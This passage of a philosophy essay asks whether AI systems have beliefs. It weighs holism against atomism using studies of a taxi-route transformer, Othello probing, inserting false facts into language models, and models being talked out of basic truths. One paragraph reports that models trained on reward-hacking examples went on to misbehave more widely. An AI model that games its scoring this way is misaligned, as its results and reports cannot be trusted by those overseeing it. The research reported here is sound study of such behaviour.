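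For an atomist, the content of the robot's record depends on what causes it. Suppose a chair in a doorway has the same effect on the robot as a shut door. The robot's record then seems to mean *blocked* rather than *shut*, just as the dog's belief might be about tall things that cats climb. Now suppose the robot learns to open shut doors by pressing a button, which does not work on chairs. A holist can say that a record now means *shut* if it leads the robot to press the button. An atomist would have to say that the robot has acquired a new state that only shut doors reliably cause. Only the holist would count pressing the button as part of what makes the record about shut doors.

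### A map of Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on sequences of turns from taxi rides through Manhattan. The most accurate one predicted legal turns 99% of the time. But the street map they reconstructed from its predictions looked nothing like Manhattan, and the network performed worse when forced to take detours. They concluded that it had not learned the true map.

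Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside this network and found an accurate map. The network had a pattern of activity for each intersection, which they could use to tell where the taxi was. They altered the pattern so that it stood for an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the network responded on at least one ride with the move that would reach the destination from the new position. They found a separate pattern for the direction of the destination. When they removed it, the network still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. Together, the two patterns guide the network's turns much as a belief about where one is and a desire to be somewhere else would.

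Beckmann and colleagues also explained the network's mistakes. The network squeezes the patterns for 4,516 intersections into a small part of its activity, so the patterns overlap. On long and unusual rides, the pattern for the true position weakens, and a wrong one can take over. When the researchers forced the taxi to make the least likely legal turn three quarters of the time, the network made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides. Most mix-ups are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns.

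This is a problem for anyone who judges by behaviour alone, since the network's mistakes had suggested that it had no coherent map. But neither group tested anything like the shut door. The detours overrode the network's choice of turn but did not close any street, and its map is stored in connections that normally stay fixed after training. The network updates its record of where the taxi is, but nobody has shown that it can record which streets are open.

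### One square of an Othello board

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on lists of moves without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Each move was one of 60 words, one for every square except the four occupied at the start of the game, and the model began with no information about how these words were related.

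After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's preferred next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. It could not simply have memorised the games. Li and colleagues trained another version on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves, and its preferred move was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

They then trained probes, which are small programs that predict what is on each square from the network's activity. The best were wrong about 1.7% of squares, whereas the same kind of probe was wrong about 26% when applied to an untrained network. However, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that these probes were complicated enough that they, rather than the network, might have been computing the board. Nanda and colleagues answered much of this worry in *Emergent Linear Representations in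 World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), where they found that a simpler probe, which only adds up weighted activations, works well if it classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

Li and colleagues also changed the network's activity so that their probe would find a different disc on one square, and checked which moves the network then predicted. Here is an example of what should happen. It is White's turn, and part of the board looks like this:

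- In row 4, there is a white disc on C4, black discs on D4 and E4, and nothing on F4.
- In column E, there is nothing on E3, black discs on E4 and E5, and nothing on E6.

White can play F4 because it traps the black discs on D4 and E4. White cannot trap anything in column E by playing E6, because there is no white disc at the other end. If the record of E4 is changed from black to white, F4 no longer traps anything in row 4, but E6 traps the disc on E5. If no other lines matter, this one change should make F4 illegal and E6 legal.

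The network's predictions changed to match the altered board. We would not expect changing its record of E4 to have this effect if that record were only a correlation that the experimenters had labelled. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy in which you hear a caller outside your window announce legal Othello moves, and then find two kinds of seeds there, laid out like the pieces in your game. If moving a seed changed the next call, you would have good reason to think that the caller was using the seeds. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its record of the board and then uses it to find legal moves.

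Li and colleagues had to repeat their change at several stages of the network's processing because later stages partly undid it. Those stages still had access to the earlier moves, which implied that the disc was black. This resembles what Dennett expected to happen if a surgeon implanted a belief that conflicted with all of a person's other beliefs. But the network may just have been recalculating the square from the list of moves, as it routinely does. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) notes that changing a single stage also had some effect, so the later stages did not undo the change completely.

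The experiment is better evidence that the record has consequences than that it is about discs. Swapping the board's rows and columns turns E4 into D5 but leaves the rules of Othello unchanged. The relations among moves are the same for both squares, so we can tell which record is about which square only by the names "E4" and "D5". An atomist can say that records get their content from whatever causes people to write down these names, but a computer program generated the 20 million random games, so no discs were involved. Li and colleagues trained another network on about 112,000 games from human championships, and its states are causally connected to real discs.

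Davidson would deny that either network believes there is a white disc on E4, for the same reasons he denied that chess computers play chess. These networks did not even learn to win, since they were trained only to predict moves. Glock could accept that a record of one square supports conclusions about several moves, but the network uses these conclusions only to predict moves. For Dennett, however, we can predict what the network will do after the change by supposing that it believes E4 is white and wants to name a legal move. Describing the network this way is more useful than saying that a thermostat wants the room to be warm.

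### Inserting one fact into a language model

A large language model contains information about almost everything people write about, so an experimenter can insert a single false fact and see how far its effects spread. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts, including that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They told the model the fact in its instructions, made targeted changes to its internal connections, or trained it on 40,000 invented documents from a world in which the fact was true. They then gave it tasks in which the fact mattered only indirectly, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens get.

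The targeted changes mostly failed. The model often picked up one aspect of the fact without connecting it to the rest. A model given the fact only in its instructions used it in related tasks but often gave it up when someone argued against it. A model trained on the documents usually used the fact in related tasks and defended it in an argument, unless the fact was absurd. Giving the model more time to think made little difference.

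The variety of the documents mattered. When Slocum and colleagues instead used 40,000 paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on related tasks. Even that description was several paragraphs long and included supporting background and possible consequences. So the method that came closest to inserting one belief worked by surrounding it with many others. Dennett would have predicted roughly this, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because some of the documents may have stated consequences that the model would otherwise have had to work out. However, the tasks looked very different from the documents.

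One absurd fact was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two objects cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model used this law to solve physics problems, and the law even affected its estimate of how likely we are to find planets around other stars. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. They also point out that the new law does not settle whether the length of the year changes or something else keeps it the same. A believer who accepts the law has to revise something but can choose what, which is similar to Quine's point about evidence. The model seems to have accepted the law in one kind of task and not in another, so it is hard to say simply whether it believed the law.

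Research also suggests that inserting a fact into a model changes only some of the answers that should follow from it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports tests of two models on questions whose answers followed logically from facts that researchers had successfully changed. One model scored 0.33 and the other 0.50, but there were suitable questions for only nine facts in the first model and eight in the second. Changing one fact can also alter a model's answers about seemingly unrelated facts whose internal representations happen to be close to its own, as *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes. These side effects do not follow lines of inference, so they are poor evidence for a web of *beliefs*, though a strict holist might welcome any sign that everything affects everything else.

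Beliefs should also affect what we learn from later experience. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) adapted the tests from Slocum and colleagues for a belief about reward hacking, getting a high score on a task by exploiting flaws in its scoring. In earlier work, models trained on examples of reward hacking had begun to misbehave in other ways. First training a model on documents meant to give it a different view of reward hacking did not prevent this wider misbehavior.

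Quine's web has a centre, where giving up a belief requires many other changes, and edges, where it requires few. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether language models protect central beliefs under pressure that includes no relevant evidence. They tried to talk eight models from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 out of five elementary truths, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. Over 20 turns, they appealed to friendship or to general doubts about whether a model can know anything. Every model gave up the truths it had defended, or suspended judgment about them, in at least some conversations, though some of the newer ones held out longer.

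After one model had agreed that the Earth is flat, it added that horizons are edges and that the sun circles overhead like a lamp. So the model connected the new claim to others, at least within the conversation. But a storyteller could do the same without believing any of the claims, and Sokol and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out pretence. They also did not test people in the same way. Their results show that the models did not reliably keep affirming these truths, but this does not show that the models never believed them, since a person can also give up a real belief under pressure.

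### From one belief to many

Holism alone does not settle whether language models have beliefs. Davidson argued that a computer cannot have one thought without many others, and that the computers of his day had no thoughts because they lacked the others. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever start from the same connection between mental states and reach the opposite conclusion. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) reports that they consider ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans". They reason that if ChatGPT answers our questions, it knows the answers, and that if it knows things, it believes them. They add that if answering is something it does, it also has intentions and goals.

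This argument requires only that a belief usually comes with others, not that it needs them, so even an atomist could accept it. Its weak point is the first step. We ordinarily infer that pupils know something from their correct answers in an exam, and Cappelen and Dever can ask why we should treat a chatbot differently. But Davidson's computer gave correct answers about the flight from Turin, and few people would conclude from this alone that it knew anything about flights. A modern chatbot is a better candidate because it can also answer questions about what a flight is, where Turin is and what would happen if the flight were cancelled. The breadth of its answers is evidence of a web, so a holist has a better reason than an atomist to be impressed by it.

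*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* objects that people's judgments about chatbots reflect a tendency to treat them as human. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that these models have unified beliefs, and would reserve terms like "belief" for carefully specified functional roles. This seems sensible given the gravity case, where the model's answer depended on how someone asked. But people's beliefs are not perfectly unified either, and Davidson required only that a believer's beliefs mostly cohere.

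Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, try to say how much coherence we should look for. They propose four conditions that a model's internal state should satisfy, to a reasonable degree, before we call it belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it mostly marks true sentences as true where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it is logically consistent, survives rephrasing, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
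- **Uniformity:** it works in the same way for different subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it to decide what to write.

Herrmann and Levinstein explicitly connect the second condition with Davidson's view that isolated beliefs would not be beliefs at all. The condition is also useful in practice. Other researchers had trained probes to tell from a model's activity whether a sentence was true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes were evidently detecting something other than truth. This does not show that the models had no beliefs, because a better probe might have detected them.

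Coherence is not sufficient either. A state that marked sentences as *believed by most Westerners* could be nearly as consistent as one that marked them as true, which is why Herrmann and Levinstein combine coherence with the other conditions. The Othello network does well on accuracy and use, but its record covers only the squares of a board, and nobody has shown that it can represent anything like "E4 is white or D5 is black". The robot with a record of each door has much the same limitation.

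Atomists can argue more directly that learned systems have beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents, which store their beliefs, plans and goals as English sentences and use a language model to decide what to do. It argues that these agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense, because they have sentences that play the right roles, and that their language of thought is English. But the model needs a great deal of other information to use any of these sentences sensibly. If an agent has stored "the kitchen door is shut" and still tries to go through that door, we will doubt that the stored sentence is a belief.

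Davidson's main objection to language models would now concern their history rather than the size of their web. In 1990 he said that programmers could add facts about flights, Turin and Tuesdays, and training on text has since supplied far more than that. But he also thought that we can have thoughts about dogs only if those thoughts trace back causally to dogs. A model trained on text has such a connection through the people who wrote about dogs. Davidson might not accept one so indirect, because he held that a machine must itself learn from its dealings with the world. The robot in the flat has the opposite problem, since it has learned from real doors but knows hardly anything else. In either case, he thought that a conversation could not settle the matter, and that an interpreter would have to watch the machine deal with things they could both observe, for long enough to see how it had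 learned about them.
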